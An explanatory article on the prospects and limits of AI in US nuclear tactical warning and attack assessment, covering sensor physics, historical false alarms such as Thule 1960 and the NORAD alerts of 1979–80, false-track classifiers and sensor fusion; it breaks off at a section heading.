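# AI in Nuclear Early Warning: Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment

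## What tactical warning does and why AI is expected there first

Tactical warning and attack assessment is the part of a nuclear command system that detects an attack under way, works out what kind of attack it is, and tells national leaders while the missiles are still in the air. The US system, called Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA), is a network of infrared satellites, ground radars, communication links and command centers. Computers have filtered US missile-warning data since the early 1960s. Many analysts expect artificial intelligence to enter nuclear command through this function or a related one, well before any government gives software a role in the decision to launch.

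ITW/AA is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems through which leaders control nuclear forces. The US system has more than 250 components, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank. The system has to meet two competing requirements: nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never go off otherwise.

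The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control: detecting and characterizing an attack, adapting nuclear plans as a crisis unfolds, holding the conferences in which the president decides, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing and directing the forces. ITW/AA is part of the first. The department also promises an "enhanced" ITW/AA and "advanced decision support technology" as part of modernizing NC3, though it does not mention AI in that passage. An older Pentagon handbook, which Cortino and Murphy follow, lists a different five, starting with "situation monitoring", a wider task that includes classified intelligence and open sources as well as sensor data.

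### Tactical and strategic warning

Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun. It usually comes from sensors and leaves minutes before impact. Strategic warning, which usually comes from intelligence, is notice that an attack may be coming, and it can arrive hours, days or longer ahead.

With strategic warning, leaders can talk to the adversary, disperse their forces or raise their alert level. They can reverse most of these steps if the warning turns out to be wrong, though the adversary may already have taken them for preparations to attack. Leaders who have only tactical warning can check the report, move themselves to safety, get bombers off the ground, and decide whether to fire before the warheads land.

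Whether a warning is strategic or tactical depends on whether missiles have been launched, not on which equipment provides it. *On the Precipice*, Peter Hays's 2026 study for the Federation of American Scientists, works through a hypothetical Russian first strike that begins with months of cyberattacks and a collapse of diplomacy. Intelligence agencies report that Russia is dispersing its mobile missiles. US satellites then pick up ambiguous heat signatures consistent with launch preparations. No missile has been launched yet, so all of this is still strategic warning, even though some of it comes from satellites used mainly for tactical warning.

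Official usage is much messier. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, issued an instruction on missile warning, SI 534-16, in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018. The institute's director, Peter Hayes (not the Peter Hays of the first-strike scenario), analyzes it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (2026). He cautions that newer rules may have replaced the instruction but thinks its basic design still holds.

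In one document, Strategic Command defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", which might come "minutes, hours, days, or longer" beforehand, probably from intelligence. The same document also uses "strategic" for the missile warning that ITW/AA produces once missiles are on their way. Herb Lin, who reviewed Hayes's paper, objected that "imminent" here covers two concepts. One is tactical warning of a strategic missile attack, which has a timescale of minutes to tens of minutes. The other is warning that a major attack is near, which rests mostly on non-technical indicators and has a timescale of at least hours and days.

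Lin's correction seems right. The terms get confused because "strategic" can describe either how early the warning comes or the size and reach of the attack. The mistake also persists outside the military. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, another primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, put launch-detecting satellites and radars under strategic warning. So an analyst who predicts "AI in strategic warning" might mean software that classifies a rocket plume or software that reads intelligence reports, and the two carry quite different risks.

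### From sensor to president

Strategic Command divides the work of warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Assessment and decision follow.

Detection means distinguishing a launch or a nuclear explosion from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. An infrared satellite normally detects a long-range missile first, by registering the heat of its rocket motor within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars detect the missile later, in the middle of its flight.

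In discrimination, operators and computers use data such as the launch point and direction of flight to work out whether a missile is heading for North America, US forces or allies. In the next step, notification, the sensor sites send the results to command centers by data link or voice. The results cover who, what, when and where.

In assessment, a senior officer judges whether the reported attack is real, where it came from, how large it is and what it is likely to hit. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace command, does this for attacks on North America. Strategic Command assesses attacks on US spacecraft and takes over if another command cannot do its part. The usual safeguard at this stage is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and radar. The second confirmation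 takes time because the missile must first come within range of a radar.

Commanders pass the assessment up the chain of command through a series of conferences over secure lines. In Hays's account, the early conferences examine the warning data, a missile attack conference coordinates the response as the evidence grows stronger, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. Few events go beyond the early conferences. According to figures Hayes cites from a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, routine missile conferences more than doubled from the late 1970s as Cold War tension rose again, and conferences to evaluate possible threats increased fourfold, but only six events led to a threat assessment conference. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons.

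All of this has to happen within a missile's flight time. Hays puts the warning available at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for submarine-launched missiles and for regional and hypersonic weapons. The president has only part of that time to decide, because detection, confirmation and the conferences come first. There must also be time afterward for the president to prove his identity with a code, for command centers to encrypt and send the order, and for crews to validate it before they can fire.

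How much those minutes matter depends on how the country plans to respond. Launch on warning is the practice of firing nuclear forces after sensors detect an attack and before its warheads land. Hays describes two alternatives. Leaders could wait for the first nuclear explosions on their own or allied territory, or they could ride out the whole attack and respond afterwards. US plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately leaves it unclear which it would choose.

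Under either of the waiting policies, a false alarm becomes clear when no warheads arrive, but under launch on warning the president may not learn of the error in time, because the decision has to be made while sensor data is the only evidence. The pressure to launch on warning comes mainly from land-based missiles, which sit in silos at fixed locations where an incoming strike might destroy them. Nobody can disable these missiles after launch, whereas bombers can be recalled and submarines at sea can stay hidden and wait. A government that did not intend to launch on warning would still want the warning, if only to save its leaders and bombers, but an error would do far less harm.

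### Two standards for a false report

Strategic Command requires greater accuracy from strategic missile warning than from theater warning. Strategic missile warning, which covers attacks on the scale that ITW/AA exists to report, must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous" because there is "little room for error". Theater warning, which covers shorter-range missiles fired at forces in a region such as the Middle East or Korea, follows a doctrine called "assured" warning. Because these missiles arrive so soon, commanders want the fastest possible report and knowingly accept more false ones.

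A false theater report mostly sends people into shelters unnecessarily, while a missed launch can kill them, and the instruction classes a missed launch as a "mission failure". A false strategic report, by contrast, could contribute to a nuclear war. The rules for operators reflect the priority on speed in theater warning. In peacetime, a theater system operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis or a war.

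Theater and strategic warning have separate standards, but the systems overlap. Both use the same infrared satellites, and the same control station in Colorado sends theater and strategic data through separate channels. Strategic Command lists misclassifying events as a known kind of error. War makes classification harder. Hayes, of the Nautilus Institute, contrasts the six to 20 missiles seen during a quiet shift at the Colorado base with the hundreds that belligerents may fire in a day in conflicts such as those in Ukraine and Iran. He worries that a mistake in a regional war could now spread quickly into a centralized global system, whereas the looser Cold War arrangement of regional commands might have limited its effects.

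Hayes also scorns the word "unambiguous", which he finds throughout the instruction. He argues that real information is normally degraded, and that a system that assumes otherwise is often misleading "if not delusional". The instruction itself supports him, since Strategic Command concedes there that the relation between doing each warning task and producing anomalous reports is adjustable, and that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". One could still defend the word as a target for what reaches the president rather than a description of the raw data.

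The two standards are better understood as different settings of the same detection threshold. If engineers set a detector to respond to fainter signals, it misses fewer launches but raises more false alarms. A better machine learning model can reduce both kinds of error at once, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and a model tuned for theater warning would have the wrong one for ITW/AA.

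### The forecast that AI would arrive through early warning

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the fullest early explanation of why AI would be used in tactical warning. It begins with the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union already saw uses for automation in their nuclear systems, largely because of launch on warning. If machines could process radar data faster, leaders would have more time to decide whether to strike back. According to Hays, computers behind the first American missile-warning radars filtered cluttered returns that people could not have sorted unaided, and by the 1970s American satellites automatically recognized infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from the background.

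Officials still kept people in place to check the data and make the decisions, because Cold War sensors and computer chips were crude and both sides' systems produced false alarms. Even Perimetr, the semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union deployed in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were dead, would have passed authority to the officers on duty in a bunker.

Against this background Boulanin and colleagues named three abilities that made machine learning attractive for early warning, which they treated together with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance:

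- Better sensing. A drone, for instance, could process its data on board and recognize a situation of interest, such as an unusual movement of troops or weapons, as well as single objects.
- Searching large and mixed collections of intelligence data for correlations.
- Prediction. Algorithms that compare many sources might show sooner, and more reliably, whether an adversary is preparing a nuclear attack.

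Together these could give a commander a clearer picture and perhaps more time.

Boulanin and colleagues expected much less from AI in command and control in the near term. It was already heavily automated, and they thought traditional rule-based programs, whose behavior engineers can trace, would be enough to automate it further. They considered machine-learning systems too unpredictable and too hard to explain for a task where an error could be catastrophic. Nuclear experts broadly agreed that such systems should be kept out of command and control even if the technology improved. Boulanin and colleagues found one notable exception, a 2019 article by two Americans, Lowther and McGiffin, calling for a fully automated American system based on machine learning.

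The argument is persuasive about where the obstacles are lowest, but it has two weaknesses. First, searching intelligence and predicting an attack contribute to strategic warning. Only better sensing applies directly to the minutes after a launch, and the example given is a surveillance drone. The case for AI in tactical warning is therefore weaker than the term "early warning" suggests. Second, warning is hard to separate from command. The Pentagon counts detection as a function of nuclear command and control, with good reason, because a president deciding under launch on warning has little to go on except what the warning system reports. An unpredictable algorithm at the sensor end can therefore still influence that decision.

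Boulanin and colleagues called any such forecast speculative and expected adoption to be slow. The US nuclear force, for example, reportedly did not replace its 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

Statements since then mostly match their prediction. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that people would keep authority over nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues note that this was the command's first annual statement with a section on AI and NC3. They expect AI's main roles to be in warning and decision support, with targeting second, and think it highly likely that integration has begun. They acknowledge that some of this is guesswork from open sources. For example, they list a new Navy data link as likely to use AI, although its manufacturer does not mention AI.

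Sylvia Mishra said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025) that sensors and early-warning components that feed nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) already use AI to identify and track possible threats, but she named no system. Hays is more guarded. He describes work on distinguishing real threats from space debris and solar reflections, and Missile Defense Agency experiments with algorithms that sort missile trajectories. This work falls short of a certified model running inside the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment (ITW/AA) system.

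GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reported on a 2026 intelligence conference speech by Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll. He argued that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, and that the military must fuse data from space sensors with intelligence. Flagging such signs, again, mainly helps with strategic warning. Correll added that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into service. SIPRI also forecast reluctance to use AI in command and control, and Hays reported in January 2026 that Washington had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

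## Detecting a launch and telling it from noise

Many things on Earth besides rocket exhaust are bright in the infrared, especially sunlight, and ground radars also detect objects that can be mistaken for missiles. Most of the work at this first stage of the warning chain is therefore discarding readings.

### What the satellites measure

The United States watched for launches with its Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites from the early 1970s. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). The newer Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) continues to watch for launches, and another generation of satellites is on the way.

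*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how a DSP satellite worked. A line of about 6,000 infrared detectors swept across the image of the Earth every ten seconds. Onboard electronics removed most of the natural background, which changes slowly, and the satellite sent only about half a percent of the data to the ground.

Choosing the right wavelengths filters out much of the noise. Burning rocket fuel produces hot water vapor and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly at around 2.7 micrometers, and carbon dioxide also radiates at 4.3 micrometers. The same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb those wavelengths, so little sunlight reflected off the ground or low cloud reaches the satellite, and the Earth looks dark.

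The air also hides the missile. The effect is strongest for satellites that look across the edge of the Earth, as Russia's do, because the light passes through more atmosphere to reach them. Forden and colleagues calculate that such a satellite detects a plume at 2.7 micrometers only once the missile has climbed 10 to 15 kilometers, and at 4.3 micrometers only at 30 to 40 kilometers. The designers accepted missing the first minute or so of a flight in return for fewer false alarms.

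A plume also changes brightness as the missile climbs. Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), a blog post by Forden, explains that unburnt fuel in the plume burns in the air at low altitude, so the plume is brightest at around 20 kilometers. Between roughly 40 and 90 kilometers there is too little oxygen for this burning, so the plume dims sharply before brightening again higher up. This pattern helps to identify a missile, but a sensor is most likely to lose track of the missile while the plume is dim.

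Sunlight can still get past the filter. Tall thunderclouds may rise above most of the water vapor that would have absorbed their reflected light. When the sun, a cloud and the satellite almost line up, the cloud reflects sunlight straight at the satellite. In a companion post, also on Arms Control Wonk (2008), Forden shows a SBIRS image from November 2006 in which clouds near the edge of the Earth shine brightly while a rocket climbs from California. He suggests that a storm front moving across the view might light up one thunderhead after another and look like a missile in flight. Reflected sunlight caused the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983.

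Aurora, interference and known satellites add to the noise, and jet afterburners are hot enough to register. Hayes notes that early DSP satellites detected Soviet Backfire bombers, and that the Americans set up a special project to exploit the data. The satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

Two of the remedies need no AI. If a satellite takes images more often, a natural event has to match a missile's path at more points to be mistaken for a missile. Forden guesses that SBIRS takes an image at least once a second. Adding a second satellite probably helps more, since a reflection that dazzles one satellite will rarely reach another in a different position. Strategic Command rates its satellite coverage of a theater as fully capable only if two satellites can view the whole theater.

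### What the radars measure

A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. This gives an object's distance and direction, and repeated echoes give its course and speed.

The first American missile-warning radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), went into service in Greenland, Alaska and England in the early 1960s. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, each search radar at the first two sites had an antenna 400 feet wide and sent out two fan-shaped beams, 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. When an object climbed through both beams, a computer could estimate its path and where it would land.

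Radars are much better at measuring how an object moves than at showing what it is. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a rocket that NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues reconstruct what the radars would have registered. The rocket's speed and altitude resembled those of an American Trident missile with its second stage burning. A spent stage trailed it at about the distance a Trident's discarded first stage would, and it shed its nosecone at a similar height. They think the radar computers were almost certainly programmed to sound an alarm when these signs appeared together.

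Warning systems can also misidentify objects already in space as missiles. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The false detection led to a rare threat assessment conference.

### The moonrise alarm at Thule

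On October 5, 1960, days after the BMEWS site at Thule, Greenland, began operating, the moon rose into its radar beams. Echoes appeared in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. At NORAD headquarters in Colorado, the display went to alarm level five, the highest at the time.

The moon is almost a quarter of a million miles away, far beyond the search radars' range of about 2,500 nautical miles. An echo from it takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then a radar has sent more pulses, and equipment built for nearer targets can match the echo to one of those later pulses.

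Accounts of the reaction differ. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the popular version, in which the radar reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and notes that some accounts describe a "sense of panic". In Ray's calmer history, the computer predicted no impact points, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues agree in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret study for the Pentagon, and add that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, did the same. These last two are the better sources, though neither is independent of the military. The delay between the two fans was another clue that the alarm was false, because planners expected a Soviet missile's whole flight to last only 33 to 46 minutes.

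The alarm was a failure of detection, caused by a source the designers had not planned for. The Air Force's 1957 requirement, as Ray summarizes it, required them to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects but did not mention the moon. Thule also lacked tracking radars, which were supposed to reduce false alarms, because the Air Force had left them out of the first phase to save money. Construction of one began that month.

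Engineers soon found a way to keep lunar echoes out of the computer. Passing vehicles and test equipment at the site then caused false reports, and later so did the growing number of satellites and fragments in orbit. The engineers fixed these problems too, but only after the false alarms had revealed them.

### The threshold and what an alarm means

The moon was easy to filter out because astronomers can predict its position, but most noise is less predictable. Real and false signals overlap, which is why Strategic Command conceded in SI 534-16 that it could never eliminate anomalous reports. Software that accepted only bright plumes that persist through several images would reject most reflections, but it would also miss some faint or short-burning missiles and delay every genuine alarm.

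How far to believe an alarm depends on more than the quality of the detector. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an attack is under way once an alarm has sounded:

P(attack | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the probability of an attack on a given day, before anyone looks at the sensors. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the system raises an alarm if an attack occurs. The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that it raises one on a day without an attack. The numerator is the probability of a true alarm, and the denominator is the probability of any alarm, true or false.

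The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The system initially catches 99 percent of attacks (d = 0.99) and produces one false alarm a year (f = 1/365). An improvement then cuts false alarms tenfold. An "alarm" is a report serious enough to reach the officers who assess attacks.

| Chance of attack that day (p) | Alarm is real, with one false alarm a year | Alarm is real, with one false alarm in ten years |
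|---|---|---|
| Quiet period: 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 2,770 | About 1 in 278 |
| Crisis: 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 78% |

In quiet times, almost all alarms from even an excellent detector are false because attacks are so rare. In a crisis, the same alarm from the same equipment has about a one in four chance of being real. How likely a tactical alarm is to be real therefore depends largely on strategic warning. If the intelligence behind that warning is wrong, officers are more likely to believe a false alarm.

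A better detector also makes its remaining errors more believable. In the crisis example, an officer whose detector gives one false alarm a year should still think an alarm is probably false. If the rate falls to one false alarm every ten years, the officer should think an alarm is probably real, although 22 percent of alarms will still be false. The danger of a mistaken launch is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one, so a tenfold cut in false alarms reduces the danger only if leaders become less than ten times as likely to act on those that remain.

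The table uses the same false alarm rate for peace and crisis, which is a generous assumption. In a crisis, more missiles and aircraft may be in the air, and commanders may loosen their rules for releasing reports. If false alarms rose to ten a year, the 27 percent would fall to about 3.5 percent. Officers on duty could not reliably tell that the rate had changed.

### How a machine would sort the tracks

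Software links successive satellite readings into a "track" if they seem to come from one moving object. A program called a classifier then sorts the tracks into missile and not missile. Engineers can write its rules by hand, for example by setting a minimum speed. With machine learning, they give the program a large archive of tracks already labeled missile or not missile, and it adjusts its calculations until the scores it assigns to tracks separate the two groups as well as possible.

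Each kind of measurement helps rule out different false alarms. A forest fire is hot but hardly moves. An aircraft using its afterburner does move, but its altitude helps distinguish it from a missile because it does not climb to the edge of space. A cloud reflection may have the wrong shape, or drift in a way no rocket would. The infrared signature adds the pattern of brightness over time, including the trough. None of these measurements is conclusive alone, and machine learning is appealing because it can find combinations that a person writing rules would miss.

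*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles and look for odd patterns in the readings that point to a faulty sensor.

The best-documented project is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which the defense company Northrop Grumman has been developing for the US Space Force. The official Space Force article *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Anita McCorvey, who led support for the missile-warning satellites, proposed the project with her team and won an internal competition that provided $3 million of its $5.4 million budget. Personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The algorithms analyze dozens of features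 of each track in real time. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the team found it could remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event.

C4ISRNET, a defense news site, reported in January 2024 that Northrop expected to deliver the software in early 2025. The Space Force had planned to accept it for operations by March of that year but does not appear to have announced doing so. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still described the project as it stood in 2024. The Space Force did accept new processing software for FORGE, its missile-warning ground system, in September 2025. In the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*, officials promised greater accuracy and more automation. It is unclear whether the false-track classifier is part of that system.

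Few performance figures have been published. Northrop Grumman's own page, *Ground Systems*, gives a 70 percent reduction in false tracks, not 80, and nobody seems to have released results from live operations. Even an 80 percent reduction would leave operators with about 240 false tracks for every real one.

The claim that the trial lost no real events is also hard to judge without knowing how many there were. If real events were as rare as in daily work, 100,000 tracks would have contained only about 83. A classifier that caught all 83 could still miss up to about 3.5 percent of real events in the long run, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The team may well have used far more tracks of real events from the archive, which would make the result stronger.

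These figures also don't fit into the Bayes calculation above, because operators dismiss nearly all of the 6,500 monthly events long before a general hears of an alarm. Fewer false tracks would leave operators less tired and perhaps make their reports quicker, but would not necessarily mean fewer serious false alarms. Serious false alarms probably come disproportionately from the events that look most like missiles, which are also the hardest for a classifier. Software using speed and altitude might have made the same mistake as the Russian radars in 1995.

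It is also not entirely clear what the operator would see. Sodders writes of reducing the false events presented to operators, but John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET that the system would still show a doubtful track to a person, who would make the decision. Showing every track with a label saves operators less work than hiding some, but it keeps people in control. If the software hides a track by mistake, nobody can catch the error in time.

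### What the training data leaves out

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so developers have no real data on one. They can simulate an attack, but a model trained on simulations learns whatever they assumed about missile plumes, clouds and the enemy's plan. Forden had a similar problem on a smaller scale in his 2008 posts. He illustrated plume brightness with data from the obsolete Titan II missile because he had none for newer rockets, and his model of a Delta II launch needed several approximations. Military engineers have much better data on individual missiles, but they have no recording of hundreds rising at once while an enemy attacks the sensors.

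The classifier also learns how common real missiles are in its archive. If nearly all the archived tracks are false, it may score an ambiguous one as false. That is sensible on an ordinary day, but on the day of an attack a track is much more likely to be real. Engineers can correct for this, but someone has to decide when to change the setting and by how much, and that decision again depends on strategic warning.

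The classifier may also reject a missile of a type missing from its training scenarios, and it could make the same error with every missile of that type in a salvo. Stengel acknowledged that developers must add new foreign weapons to those scenarios. Lockheed Martin's *First Next-Gen GEO-Based Missile Warning Satellite Successfully Completes Environmental Testing* (2025) describes sensors designed for new missiles that burn faster and dimmer, leaving less heat to detect and less time to detect it. New satellites also change the data. Northrop trained its software on SBIRS tracks, and Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

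An enemy may also try to deceive the system by hiding a launch or creating false signals. This worry long predates machine learning. After tests in 1961, the Air Force asked for ten improvements, costing more than $40 million, to protect the BMEWS radars from jamming and similar interference. Wainstein and colleagues conceded that an enemy could spoof or black out the radars, but pointed out that commanders could treat the interference as a sign of attack. This gives some protection against surprise, but commanders could also mistake an innocent fault for hostile interference. With a learned classifier, developers also cannot list every input that would fool it, and a capable adversary might find some of them first.

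Real launches are plentiful, however, which makes the shortage of data less severe than it sounds. Wainstein and colleagues report that in 1966 and 1967 an over-the-horizon radio system detected 198 of 210 Soviet intercontinental missile tests. Lockheed Martin credits SBIRS with early warning of hundreds of missiles fired at Israel in 2024. Hayes reports six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift and hundreds in a day of war.

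The lower figure comes from a YouTube video and does not match the Space Force's numbers. At 1,200 false alarms to each real event, 6,500 events a month would include only five or six real ones, fewer than in a single quiet shift. The two counts must cover different things. Either way, a few days of heavy fighting can produce more real launches than months of peace, along with the fires, aircraft and overlapping plumes that a peacetime archive lacks.

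Most of these wartime launches involve shorter-range missiles, which burn for less time and follow different paths than intercontinental missiles. They are still good training data for recognizing a rocket plume, and intercontinental tests provide some of the missing data. A single missile rising from a silo may look the same in a test as in a war. An attack differs from a test in the number of missiles, where they are heading and the political situation, and the archive has no positive example of such an attack for a machine to learn from.

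## Combining satellites, radars and intelligence into one picture

When a satellite detects a plume and a radar detects a moving object, a person or a computer has to decide whether both readings come from the same missile. Engineers call this step correlation. Sensor fusion goes further and combines all the data into one account of where the event began, how many missiles are flying and where they are heading.

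### Matching the reports

Correlation software uses the satellite's estimate of the launch point, time and heading to predict where the missile should be when it comes within range of a radar. When the radar detects an object, the software measures the distance between the predicted and observed positions and compares it with the expected error. If that error is about 50 kilometers, an object 60 kilometers from the predicted position is a plausible match, but one 300 kilometers away is almost certainly something else.

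Engineers have to choose how closely detections from different sensors must match before the software treats them as the same object. If the cutoff is too loose, the software may match a missile plume to an unrelated object and produce a false confirmation. If it is too strict, the software may show one missile as two or leave a real launch unconfirmed.

Duplicate reports are also a problem. According to Hayes, the US system reports the same event over a fast peacetime link and a slower link built to survive an attack, and the correlation center has to delete the second copy. Strategic Command also lists a known error called "double release", in which operators report one missile under two track numbers.

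### Why two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology works because what fools one kind of sensor rarely fools the other. A sunlit cloud can look like a plume to a satellite but gives no missile-like radar echo. The moon fooled the radar at Thule but has no rocket exhaust for a satellite to detect. In the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this a "fundamental and critical design feature". They expected the coastal radars to confirm submarine-launched missiles first, and the northern radars to confirm intercontinental missiles several minutes later.

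A second sensor can confirm that a missile is real, but not what it is for. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. One seemed to be heading toward the United States, which led to a threat assessment conference. Because the missile was real, a second sensor would only have confirmed the launch.

If the second sensor detects nothing, the launch could still be real, because even top-rated coverage can have gaps. Strategic Command gives infrared or radar coverage its top rating once it reaches 75 percent of the threat area.

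Only the United States, Russia and China are known to have both launch-detecting satellites and long-range warning radars. Russia launched six satellites of its current type between 2015 and 2022, but outside analysts doubt that all of them still work. Ukrainian drones also damaged its warning radar at Armavir in May 2024.

China built its system much later. By 2026 it had infrared satellites in high orbit and several large radars. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power cites claims that the satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. The Pentagon thinks China is moving toward launch on warning. Little is publicly known about how China combines satellite and radar data or how often these sensors have raised false alarms.

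The other nuclear-armed states lack launch-detecting satellites, long-range warning radars or both. Britain hosts a warning radar at Fylingdales but depends on American satellites. France has flown experimental warning satellites but has no operational ones. India and Israel have long-range radars but no known launch-detecting satellites, though Israel receives American warnings. Pakistan and North Korea have no known system of either kind. AI cannot make up for a missing sensor. Comparing two programs' analyses of the same radar data may reveal mistakes in either, but both analyses still rely on the same physical measurement.

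### November 9, 1979

In 1979 NORAD was still developing its new 427M computer system while using it to process live warnings. On November 9, data from a simulated Soviet attack entered the live system. Screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command center showed a mass attack.

The false alarm convincingly resembled an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). The National Security Archive's 2020 briefing book puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*, mentions more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, presumably part of that total.

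NORAD launched ten fighters. The president's emergency airborne command post also took off, without the president or the defense secretary, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert.

The satellites and some radars sent data straight to the command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the direct data did not match the output of NORAD's computers. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal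 assessment.

After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although the popular explanation is that someone loaded the wrong tape.

NORAD staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force paid $16 million for a test center away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office.

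The center did not begin work until September 1980. In the meantime, Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had made a recurrence impossible. Less than four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On March 5, the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. On March 6, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position during a satellite test. Staff caught both errors quickly, partly because generals were supervising the tests, and no forces reacted.

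### June 3, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count reached 200. The duty officers called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Strategic Air Command still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. The display then showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

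Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the data was wrong:

- No sensor had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not develop as they would in an attack.
- The command posts were getting different numbers from one another.

*3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from the National Security Archive, says that NORAD's own displays showed nothing and that there were no reports from the directly connected coastal radars.

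The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That step automatically triggered other preparations. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours, even though NORAD's commander had confirmed before takeoff that there was no attack.

NORAD then ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. On June 6 the false attack reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a device that assembled outgoing messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages formatted like real attack reports, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again.

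NORAD changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled attack reports, and added software to check each outgoing message against its input. It also installed a screen that let its staff see, for the first time, what NORAD was sending to others. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. According to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs went further and ordered commanders not to raise their forces' readiness on computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed it.

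In both alarms the sensors worked and the fault came later. The 1979 error entered the computers that turn sensor reports into an attack picture, where fusion software would run. The 1980 fault was in a chip in the equipment that sent out the results. Better fusion software would not have prevented that failure, and its output would have passed through the same chip. A second path that bypassed the central computers exposed both errors.

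In 1985, after the repairs, GAO told Congress that NORAD was still reporting false events. GAO also found that NORAD's computers processed data differently from those at the other command posts, and later warned that this could lead to conflicting assessments during an attack. Making every screen agree would remove that confusion, but disagreement between screens was also one of the clues that the June 1980 warnings were false.

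### When two sources share a mistake

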